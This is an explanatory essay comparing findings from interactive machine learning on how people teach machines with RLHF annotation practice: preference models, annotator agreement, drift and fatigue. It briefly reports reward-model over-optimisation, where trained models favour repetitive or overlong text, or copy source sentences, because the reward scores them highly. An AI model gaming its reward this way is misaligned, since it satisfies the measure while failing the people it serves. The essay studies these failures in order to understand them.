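# Interactive machine learning findings that RLHF annotation practice ignored and later rediscovered

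## What is interactive machine learning, and how does human feedback train a language model?

In interactive machine learning (IML), a person gives input to a learning system, sees the updated model at once and adjusts the next input. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model, now usually a language model, to produce outputs that people rate highly. Both methods learn from people's opinions of what a machine has just done.

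From roughly 2000 to 2017, researchers in interactive machine learning studied how people behave when they teach a machine. They reported that teachers' effort changes over a session, that teachers give rewards as encouragement, and that they want to say more than the interface lets them. After 2020, developers who train language models on human judgments began to report problems with those judgments, some of which seem similar to the earlier findings. Whether they are the same problems depends largely on how each practice works.

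### Teaching in a tight loop

In ordinary machine learning, the person who knows the subject works at some distance from the model. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a review of research on the users of interactive machine learning systems, describes engineers who clustered protein structures for a group of biochemists. The engineers presented a clustering at a meeting, heard complaints such as that two proteins didn't belong together or that a cluster was too small, and then retuned the algorithm before the next meeting. Frustrated by this process, Caruana and colleagues, who ran the project, wrote algorithms that let an expert try many clusterings in one sitting.

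In *Interactive machine learning*, Ware and colleagues (2001) used the title phrase to describe people building a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) by hand on a two-dimensional visual display, without help from a learning algorithm. The phrase's present meaning comes from Fails and Olsen (2003), who proposed in *Interactive Machine Learning* a cycle in which the user trains a classifier, looks at what it does and corrects it. Their tool, Crayons, let a designer who knew nothing about image processing teach a computer to pick out part of a camera image by painting on it.

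The worked example in their paper is a classifier that separates a hand from its background. Knox reproduced it in *Interactive Machine Learning*, for an MIT course in 2013. From a few brushstrokes, Crayons produced a classifier that roughly told skin from background but labelled too much of the image as background. The designer painted more skin where it had failed. The next version caught most of the hand but also some of the background, so the designer corrected it again. Twenty images of 77,000 pixels each could have supplied over a million training examples, but the number stayed around 100,000 because designers painted only the pixels that needed correcting. The training data therefore depended on the model's latest mistakes. Olsen, in a talk also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, put the whole cycle at four to five seconds and made the general point that a user in a tight loop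 changes the distribution of the training data.

Amershi and colleagues boiled the idea down to three adjectives. Updates are rapid (the model changes immediately after the input), focused (only one aspect of it changes) and incremental (it doesn't change by much). A person with no training in the subject can then steer by cheap trial and error. Influence runs the other way as well: a cellist who was teaching software to recognise her gestures discovered that her own bowing was less precise than she had believed. For that reason the reviewers held that nobody can study such a system in isolation from its user, and much of the article is about people. Its main claims about them are these:

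- People are not oracles, and a constant stream of questions from a learner annoys them and makes some of them stop paying attention.
- They give learners more positive feedback than negative.
- They use feedback to point at what the learner should do next, even after an experimenter has told them that they cannot.
- Given a free hand, they offer much more than labels, such as new features for the system to use or different weights for the old ones.
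- They like to know how the system works, and the more they learn about it the more satisfied they are with its output.
- They label most accurately when they can see enough context and the system's current prediction, without its uncertainty.
- They train better models when the interface summarises how good the current one is, and when they can undo what they did.
- They put effort into teaching only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the cost.

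These claims vary in strength. The reviewers chose their case studies to show why users deserve study, not to survey the field exhaustively, and they warned that more control and transparency do not automatically make a system better. They also noticed that different fields had different names (relevance feedback, programming by demonstration, socially guided machine learning) for much the same activity, and worried that researchers might duplicate one another's work.

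### From choices to a trained model

RLHF has its own origins in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to two groups who in 2011 independently replaced the numerical reward with judgments of the form "this behaviour is better than that one". For language models, the standard reference is InstructGPT, an OpenAI system built on GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

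A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text from the internet, which is different from doing what a user asks. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers by hand. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which covered some 13,000 prompts. The later stages of training start from the resulting model.

Next, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and an annotator (a person, usually paid, who judges outputs to produce training data) compares them. Many developers show two answers at a time. OpenAI showed between four and nine and asked for a ranking, which is a quick way to get pairs because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair yields a preference label, a record that the annotator judged one output better than the other.

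OpenAI then fitted a reward model, which is a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The contractors also rated the overall quality of answers on a scale from 1 to 7, but the reward model learned only from their rankings, so something has to connect choices to scores. That something is usually the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B given their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

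$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. The difference is 2, so the formula gives about an 88 per cent chance that an annotator picks A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If the annotator picked A, the loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability) is only 0.13 and the scores hardly move. If the annotator picked B, the loss is 2.13 and training changes the scores much more, shrinking the gap. Over tens of thousands of prompts, the scores settle at the values that best fit all the choices together.

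Scores of 103 and 101 would have given the same 88 per cent. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. An annotator who thinks both answers are terrible cannot record that in a preference label. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown.

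The formula also has no term for who is choosing, how long that person has been annotating, or how the model behaved a few minutes earlier. It treats all disagreement as random noise around one true difference in quality. Annotators often disagree, and OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Some researchers multiply the score difference by a coefficient for each annotator. In the example, an annotator with a coefficient of 1 would pick A 88 per cent of the time, and one with a coefficient of 0.25 would pick it 62 per cent of the time. But Liu and colleagues observe that many of these versions assume an annotator's expertise is the same in every context.

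The last step uses no new human labels. The language model answers a further set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without constraints this goes wrong, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for answers unlike those it learned from. Optimisation will then favour answers whose scores are too high. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive and overlong text that scores well but that people dislike.

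Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the quantity to maximise on average is

$$r(x,y) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made answer A twenty times as likely as it was at the start, and $\tau$ is 0.1, then A's score of 3 shrinks to 2.7. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

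Developers can repeat the process by collecting new choices between the improved model's answers, though OpenAI took most of its InstructGPT comparisons from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. The method worked well enough to spread. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

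### What had joined human choices by 2026

Human annotators are expensive, so language models now make many of the choices between answers, a practice called AI feedback. Constitutional AI was an early large-scale example. Anthropic gave a model two answers and some written principles, and the model picked the answer that fitted the principles better. In *Lecture 7* of a course on the subject, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between one and ten dollars or more, while an AI preference costs less than a cent, and says AI feedback has become the default.

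Rubrics are a newer variant. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, often written by a language model, and a judge model scores answers against it. For a prompt asking a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts, one criterion is that there are exactly five, and a more subjective one is that the language stimulates curiosity. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program instead of opinions to check whether the answer is right. Liu and colleagues regard such checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since these programs can't score helpfulness or tone.

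According to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, although the exact mix of human and AI labels in current models is not public. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. The 2014 review casts some doubt on the claim that human labels have little bias. Teachers who praise too much, or who use rewards to steer, depart from the assumed behaviour in a consistent direction, so collecting more labels from them would not average out the bias.

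### An end user and a paid annotator

The teacher in an IML study is typically an end user who trains one system for personal use. That person decides what counts as success, sees the effect of each input within seconds and can stop when the result is good enough.

RLHF annotators are paid to give feedback. OpenAI's contractors passed a screening test, followed detailed written instructions and judged answers to prompts that came largely from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor reading only the prompt might misunderstand what the customer had wanted. According to Lambert, a developer usually signs a contract with a data vendor, agrees on instructions with the vendor and receives labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The developer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

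RLHF also has a feedback loop, but it runs through the developer's engineers. The annotator submits a batch and doesn't see how it changed the model. This is similar to the arrangement that exasperated Caruana and colleagues, except that the biochemists at least saw the next clustering.

RLHF has some features of interactive machine learning. Developers prefer comparisons between outputs of their recent models, so a later batch may include outputs from a model trained on earlier batches. Anthropic's early interface had annotators hold a conversation with the model and choose between two replies. ChatGPT has sometimes asked end users which of two replies is better, but their choices may help train a later model or be used only for evaluation, and the users see no immediate change.

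Someone training a personal music recommender labels songs according to their own opinion, but it is less clear whose opinion a paid annotator's labels express. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three possibilities. The annotator may be extending the designers' own judgment, supplying independent evidence about some fact, or exercising authority on behalf of the wider population. An unexpected label looks like a mistake if the annotator is extending the designers' judgment, but it might be exactly what the developer needs if the annotator is acting on behalf of the population.

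Whether RLHF annotation counts as interactive machine learning depends on the definition. Knox, who co-wrote the 2014 review, gave students a two-part test: the person must interact with the learner in a tight loop, and must intend the input to teach it. Labelling games failed the test because the labelling ended before the learning began, and most batch annotation would fail for the same reason. Kaufmann and colleagues nevertheless class RLHF as a sub-field of interactive reinforcement learning, and they consider it a practical strength that the human need not be present continuously.

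Whether RLHF counts as interactive machine learning matters less than which of the field's findings apply to it. A finding about teachers who react to a learner's progress may not apply to annotators who compare two finished texts and never interact with the model again. A finding about attention, or about wanting to say more than the feedback form allows, is more likely to apply, though pay and quality checks could still change how people behave.

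### Four checks

To say that RLHF practice ignored a lesson and later rediscovered it is to make several claims at once, and any of them can turn out to be false. For each lesson there are four things to establish:

1. Had someone documented it by early 2017? Later that year Christiano and colleagues published the paper that, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, others often cite as the seminal reference for RLHF.
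2. Did published RLHF protocols act on it, for instance in the instructions, the interface or the way developers check annotators' work?
3. Did the problem appear after 2020 in the pipelines that train language models?
4. Did the people who reported it cite the earlier work?

A finding counts as a rediscovery only if the answers to the four questions are yes, no, yes and no, in that order. If the first answer is no, the problem is new. If the second is yes, the builders used the lesson, wherever they learned it.

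The evidence is weaker for some of these than for others. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and as of 2026 knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and their methods for collecting it. A developer may have acted on a lesson without publishing it, and a problem may have gone unreported because nobody outside could look for it. Citations are easier to check, but researchers who didn't cite the earlier work may still have known about it.

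## Did the builders of RLHF pipelines know and use the earlier work?

The builders of RLHF pipelines knew at least some of the earlier algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They mention TAMER, a system by Knox and Stone that learns to predict how a human trainer will reward each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. They also mention a paper that MacGlashan and colleagues released in January 2017.

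"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" discusses TAMER and MacGlashan's agent in terms of engineering. It says TAMER had tackled much simpler problems, in which an agent could learn the desired behaviour fairly quickly. It also says MacGlashan's agent learned only while a person was giving it feedback, which wouldn't work for an Atari game that takes thousands of hours of play to master.

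MacGlashan and colleagues had found that a trainer's feedback on an action depends on how well the learner has been behaving. The finding is in their paper's title, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, where "policy" means the learner's current way of choosing actions. Christiano and colleagues don't discuss it. They may have thought it wouldn't matter when people compare two clips instead of scoring one, but they don't say so.

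### What the later papers cite

Christiano and colleagues do not cite the 2014 review by Amershi and colleagues or Thomaz and Breazeal's experiments from the 2000s, in which volunteers used rewards to train a simulated robot. Either could have served as an introduction to how people teach machines.

OpenAI soon applied the method to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges a long history of learning rewards from people through interaction, but the works it cites there date from 2017 and 2018. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and Ouyang and colleagues then built InstructGPT. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues compared their work mostly with other recent language models, such as InstructGPT and Google's LaMDA, in *Training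 a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The table shows which of these papers cite the four works on human teachers.

| Paper | TAMER | MacGlashan and colleagues | Thomaz and Breazeal | Amershi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Yes, for the algorithm | Yes, for the algorithm | No | No |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | No | No | No | No |
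| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | No | No | No | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | No | No | No | No |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 (related-work section) | No | No | No | No |

Only one of the five papers cites any of this work, and it does so for the algorithms. But the five papers are far from independent. Paul Christiano or Dario Amodei is an author of every one, and each OpenAI paper builds on the methods of the one before, so an early citation habit could easily have carried over into the later papers.

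The OpenAI researchers used some evidence about human judgment from outside interactive machine learning. Stiennon and colleagues cited research on evaluating chatbots to support their decision to collect comparisons rather than ratings. But these teams seem to have learned most of what they report about annotators through working with them.

### What they learned from their own annotators

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and, for Atari, instructions to play the game for five minutes before judging any clips. The contractors then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell".

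The instructions told contractors that they would be trying to teach an AI, something many later annotators did not know about their own work. They also told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and to disregard how the agent had got there, which should weaken policy-dependent feedback. Comparing clips should weaken it too, since a contractor who has become stricter over time is presumably stricter about both clips. There is no sign that the researchers were thinking of policy-dependent feedback. They chose comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent that way.

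They did make some allowance for human error. Their reward model assumed that a contractor answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the Bradley-Terry probability $P$ of choosing a clip to

$$P' = 0.9P + 0.05$$

If the ordinary formula gives an 88 per cent chance that someone picks the better clip, this version gives 84 per cent. The chance never goes above 95 per cent, however far apart the scores are. The error rate is the same for everybody and doesn't change between the first clip and the thousandth.

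On most of the Atari games, agents trained on human choices did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of choices by a program that knew the true score. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the human choices sometimes did worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed or worked at an uneven pace, so that too many labels came from one stretch of training. In the driving game Enduro, however, the agent trained on human choices did better than one trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm, and people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. This looks a lot like the earlier finding that teachers use rewards to guide a learner towards the next step. The researchers offered this behaviour as an explanation for the good result but did not connect it to that research.

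Ziegler and colleagues hired annotators through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and at first asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Good annotators used the scale differently from one another, and when most scores were 7 or 8, someone could get past the quality checks with a simple strategy. The scores also drifted during training as annotators adjusted to the changing model's output. This is at least close to policy-dependent feedback, but they describe it in an appendix without citing MacGlashan. They did act on the problem, though, by dropping ratings and asking annotators to pick the best of four texts instead.

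The new format didn't prevent a problem with quality control. In the main summarisation experiments, annotators judged new output while the model was still training. To catch careless work, Scale mixed in test items on which several trusted annotators had already agreed. Annotators couldn't tell these from real items at first, but the test items became recognisable as the model's writing changed. By the time the checks identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

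The resulting model copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts, which worried the researchers. They had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check, so the researchers suspected that some annotators were looking mainly for copying to work faster.

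In another of their mishaps, a bug reversed the sign of the reward during an overnight training run. Annotators had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They later wished that any annotator could have halted the run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord.

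### Close contact

Stiennon and colleagues took the copying episode as a lesson about managing people. They sent annotators work in large batches and retrained the model between batches, which left more time to check the work. They also stayed in close touch with the annotators.

The researchers first did many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few early annotators, then wrote instructions for a larger group. New annotators went through paid training, where they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. After that they had a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements. OpenAI paid them by the hour, not by the comparison, which removes one reason to rush, but they had to meet a minimum speed to keep the job.

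The interface was also designed with unusual care. Before reading the original post, annotators wrote down what they thought each summary meant, because ambiguities are harder to notice once you know what a summary is supposed to say. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale, and could explain their decision or object to the question.

Annotators strongly preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary that came with it, which might have been the old copying problem again. The researchers looked at 143 of these judgments and picked the 20 that most clearly favored the opening sentences. In 13 of the 20, the reference summary had left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The annotators had good reasons for their choices, which would have been easy to put down to carelessness without their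 explanations.

Stiennon and colleagues called shifts in annotators' standards over time "labeler drift". They checked for it by including comparisons between one fixed early model and the reference summaries in most batches. If annotators began to favour one side more than before, their standards had probably changed. The preference stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence against a large shift over the project. But the check compared batches, so it couldn't detect an annotator whose work got worse during each day.

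Ouyang and colleagues kept the chat room and the detailed instructions. They also kept their team of full-time contractors small to allow close communication. Candidates had to agree with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, and had to write good replies to sensitive prompts.

Anthropic's approach was looser. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Those testing for harm picked the more harmful of a model's two replies. Anthropic warned them that this work might be upsetting and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. It also retrained its models roughly weekly and gave the crowdworkers the new versions, so they were working with a learner that changed over time.

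### Did the contact help?

Agreement rates offer a rough test. With four options, two people choosing at random agree 25 per cent of the time, and with two options they agree half the time, so the raw figures from different projects aren't comparable. One fix is to rescale them so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

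In a table of results for Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues give 38 per cent agreement between an author and an annotator, choosing among four. That comes to only 0.17. Two authors agreed 61 per cent of the time, or 0.48. (Their main text gives 46 per cent for authors and annotators, a figure that the table assigns to pairs of annotators. It would raise the 0.17 to 0.28.)

A year later, on one set of two-way comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, and researchers with each other 73 per cent. Corrected for chance, these figures are 0.54 and 0.46. The researchers agreed with one another about as much as before, but the annotators now agreed with them at least as much. The remaining disagreement probably came more from the difficulty of the task than from any misunderstanding of it. The comparison with the earlier figures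 is crude, since the models and summaries had also changed, and the move to batches could account for some of the gain. Still, the improvement is big, and close contact seems the most likely reason for much of it.

High agreement doesn't prove that annotators are judging the right thing. If the table is correct, the 2019 annotators agreed with one another about Reddit summaries more often than they agreed with the authors (46 per cent against 38). A shared shortcut, such as checking for copying, would produce that pattern. On a second task, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, they agreed with one another less often than with the authors (38 per cent against 44). Ziegler and colleagues called it perilous to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who had trained it.

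Ouyang and colleagues brought in a second group for evaluation, from the same vendors but without the screening test. This group agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the screened contractors, and liked InstructGPT about as much. The main purpose of the screening was to find people who notice sensitive content, and an overall agreement rate would barely reflect that ability, so these results don't show that the screening was pointless.

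The developers also knew of a simple way to get more reliable labels, but mostly chose not to use it. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer of three annotators, agreement with researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent. They still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could label more comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues did the same, citing cost. This may well have been right for training a reward model. In the summarisation project, discarding labels from the less reliable annotators didn't improve the reward model, and including low-confidence labels worked better than omitting them.

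"Ignored" therefore seems about right as a description of what the RLHF papers cited, but too strong for how annotation was done. By 2020 OpenAI was acting on several things that interactive machine learning researchers would have told it: people apply rating scales inconsistently, their standards can change, and they often have feedback that doesn't fit in the label. OpenAI had mostly learned these things on its own, and in the process had trained at least one model that did little except copy.

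RLHF researchers didn't adopt the earlier work's habit of studying annotators for their own sake. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the effect of different instructions and interfaces on annotators' data needed more study, and called the design of feedback interfaces an interesting problem in human-computer interaction. Researchers in that field had by then worked on versions of the problem for about two decades, though with much simpler learners.

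### Attempts to join the two literatures

Some researchers tried to connect interactive machine learning with RLHF. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues covers both, and Lindner and El-Assady argued more pointedly for the connection in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022). The title refers to the standard assumption that a person's chance of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

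Lindner and El-Assady argued that this is too simple, and that a realistic model of a person giving feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic, because people differ from one another, respond to the situation and change over time. The 10 per cent error rate in the 2017 paper accounts for none of this. Lindner and El-Assady's paper is a call for research, however, and doesn't show how much a reward model would improve if it included all three properties.

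In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Metz, Lindner, El-Assady and another colleague proposed a framework for human feedback. They wrote that its applications in reinforcement learning are often narrow and disregard human factors, and they drew on interactive machine learning for ways to design better systems.

Whether this complaint is fair depends on what counts as a human factor. If the term means clear instructions, hourly pay and someone to ask about confusing cases, the complaint doesn't apply to the summarisation project at all. The complaint fits much better if the term means studying how a person's feedback changes with the interface, the time of day or the learner's recent behaviour, and then building the answer into the model. None of OpenAI's papers from 2017 to 2022 does that. Stiennon and colleagues come closest with their check for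 drift, but they used it only to detect drift, and it found none.

### What nobody can check

Some of the earlier findings are about things that the RLHF papers don't report. Christiano and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues, and Stiennon and colleagues describe their annotation in some detail, but none gives the length of a working session or says when in a session each label was given. Both summarisation projects gave some items to several annotators, which measures agreement between annotators, but neither reports giving the same person an item twice, which would measure each annotator's consistency.

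The papers are similarly vague about pay. Stiennon and colleagues disclose that they paid by the hour but not how much. To show that human feedback had become about as cheap as computing, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would take about five hours and cost $36 at the American minimum wage, but this estimate isn't a record of what anyone earned. Readers can't use these papers to test whether tired or hurried annotators gave worse labels.

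Newer pipelines are even harder to assess because of the secrecy Lambert describes. A laboratory might now limit annotation sessions, repeat items and teach new staff about Thomaz and Breazeal's work without outsiders knowing.

Even the developers may not fully know how their data was produced. In 2019 Scale ran the quality checks, adjusted them during the project and threw out the work of annotators who failed them. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Scale's customers don't see the details. If anyone was applying lessons about how people behave over a long day of labelling, it could have been Scale.

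## Do people's ratings get worse as they keep rating?

OpenAI's early papers don't record when in a working session an annotator gave each label, so evidence about long stretches of rating has to come from elsewhere. Researchers in interactive machine learning noticed early on that people's feedback changes over time, but they disagreed on the direction of the change and mostly measured the amount of feedback rather than its quality.

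### A chat agent and a cake

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met to chat. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes how it learned from the other users. Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions, such as introducing two people to each other, quoting the sports pages or staying silent. Anyone could reward or punish it by typing a command. Hugging or spanking it also counted, but for less.

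Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, or about one event for every twenty actions. Its average reward fell over the five months, which in reinforcement learning normally means the learner is failing.

Isbell and colleagues concluded that people who are getting what they want see no need to keep giving feedback. They based this largely on two dedicated trainers, User M and User S. User M liked roll calls, a local word game in which everyone who agrees with a statement joins in, and the policy that Cobot learned for M chose roll calls 99 per cent of the time. Yet both M and S gave fewer rewards and punishments as the months went by.

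Isbell and colleagues also blamed boredom. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and a feature that excited them at first could later irritate them. The researchers admitted that this was difficult to quantify, but another user, O, seemed to dislike roll calls most when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. To someone without a record of the earlier roll calls, O's ratings might have looked careless.

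Tiredness is a poor explanation for User M, who was one of the most active trainers but gave feedback only about four times a day, or 594 times in total. But the evidence for satisfaction comes from very few people, since 218 of the 254 users gave feedback 20 times or fewer.

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) report in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that trainers in several studies of TAMER also gave a lot of feedback early on and very little later. They suggest that people may get tired of pressing buttons. Partly for this reason, they filmed 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum teaching an agent to play a Mario game, to see whether smiles and frowns could eventually replace button presses.

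Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, also expected a decline. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake by sending positive or negative messages with a mouse. But the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session. It averaged 0.77 over the whole session, and by the third quarter many participants gave about one reward per action or more.

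Thomaz and colleagues thought the participants had worked out how Sophie learned. She explored more or less at random, and her learning showed only when she started again after a failure, so she seemed to improve in sudden jumps. In interviews, people said they had realised at some point that their feedback was helping even when nothing happened straight away, and had then given more of it. During the same sessions, many of them stopped giving rewards attached to a particular object because these didn't seem to be working. They were right, since Sophie's algorithm treated these rewards like any others.

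This result shouldn't reassure anyone who manages annotators on long shifts. Participants could stop whenever they felt they had done enough, so they didn't have to keep rating when tired. Their pay also depended on how much of the cake Sophie could bake without help, which gave them a reason to keep going until she had learned.

### Why a teacher goes quiet

Suppose a trainer gives 40 rewards in the first ten minutes and only 10 in the last ten. If the trainer is tired, a break should bring the rate back up, and the agent's behaviour shouldn't matter much. If the trainer is satisfied with the agent, a break will change nothing, but the feedback will return once the agent starts making mistakes. The drop could also come from the policy-dependent feedback that MacGlashan and colleagues described, in which a trainer who isn't tired and still wants the agent to improve may praise a move when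 the agent is a beginner but not when it is an expert.

Knox, Glass and colleagues came close to testing these explanations against each other in *How humans teach agents*. According to Li and colleagues, they made the agent deliberately behave worse whenever the trainer's feedback slowed, and trainers responded with more feedback. The agent also performed worse, so the method isn't worth copying. Fatigue alone wouldn't predict this recovery, although a tired trainer may still react to an obvious mistake. Li and colleagues had also found that trainers gave more feedback when they could see how their agent compared with other people's. Falling motivation seems to explain at least part of the decline in feedback.

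Later summaries have tended to blur these explanations. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) attribute the drop in feedback to user fatigue and cite Cobot as an example, although Isbell and colleagues attributed Cobot's drop to satisfaction and boredom. They also say that the quality of feedback falls over time, by which they mean that people give less positive feedback. But a trainer may praise less just because they have become harder to please. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi do add that the decline depends on how the agent behaves.

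### Annotators who can't go quiet

Much of this doesn't carry over to RLHF. A satisfied Cobot user could stop giving feedback, but an annotator has to answer every item and usually can't see the model improve from one item to the next. An annotator who puts in less effort still produces the same number of labels, but the labels get worse, for instance because the annotator rates text without reading it or presses the same button over and over.

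Survey researchers use "satisficing" to mean choosing whatever answer is quick and easy, and "straightlining" to mean giving the same answer every time. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, include both among the problems that researchers miss when they test their methods on simulated annotators. They add that people may improve with practice, because the task is unfamiliar at first and repetitive afterwards, so practice could hide or outweigh the effects of fatigue. They knew of no study that had tried to measure fatigue in reinforcement learning.

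The most detailed evidence of a decline comes from a simpler job, labelling tweets. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students, all native Setswana speakers, sort 3,565 tweets into positive, negative, neutral and two rarer classes. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets, and the software logged the time of every label. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

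Their labels also became more repetitive, which Abdulmumin and colleagues call autopilot. In the training round, the students gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average. By the last two batches, this rose to between 1.7 and 1.9. Two of the three students also had more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement was lowest.

The increase sounds tiny, and it helps to know what chance would produce. In the final dataset about 15 per cent of the tweets are positive, 42 per cent negative and 43 per cent neutral. A careful annotator working through shuffled tweets with that mix would have an average run of

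$$\frac{1}{1 - (0.15^2 + 0.42^2 + 0.43^2)} \approx 1.6$$

The students started slightly below this figure and ended slightly above it. A batch with an unusual number of neutral tweets could push the average up even if the students were still paying attention. But all three students labelled the same tweets and only two showed a consistent increase, which the tweets alone can't easily explain.

Labeling speed was a poor guide to quality. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training round to under nine by the sixth batch. But the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and they spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

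The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 for the 2,148 they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and a similar sense of where the borderlines are.

This result is hard to interpret. The students were on average less than a day apart in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the last, so wide gaps mostly came in late batches. The end of term may also have mattered, since agreement fell most sharply in a batch that coincided with tests and deadlines. And 0.98 is remarkably high for tweets where, according to the researchers, the line between negative and neutral is often ambiguous. The three students were supposed to work independently, and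 there's no evidence that they didn't, but they could easily have discussed the tweets when they were working through the same list at about the same time.

Falling agreement also doesn't show who got worse, or whether anyone did. If one student's idea of "neutral" shifted, agreement could drop considerably even if the other two rated as carefully as before.

### Skipped endings

Comparing two chatbot answers takes more reading than labelling a tweet, and annotators skip some of it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people online to judge ten pairs of answers each, drawn from 1,000 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The text was blurred except under the mouse pointer. Annotators rarely skipped the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end. They also skipped more of the answer they rejected, an average of 22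 words compared with 16 in the answer they chose.

Annotators who disagreed had read about as much of the text as those who agreed, so de Langis and colleagues infer that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the labels. But a mistake that every annotator makes doesn't show up as disagreement. If an answer goes wrong in its last paragraph and all three annotators stopped reading before then, they will agree and all be wrong. De Langis and colleagues recognise that annotators could miss something relevant, and suggest asking them comprehension questions about the later parts of each answer.

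Skipping endings seems to be how people read when all they have to do is pick a winner. Fatigue that builds up over a long day probably isn't the cause, since nobody judged more than ten pairs. That is too few to tell whether people skip more in their fifth hour of rating. De Langis and colleagues also left out the longest tenth of the texts, where people have the most to skip.

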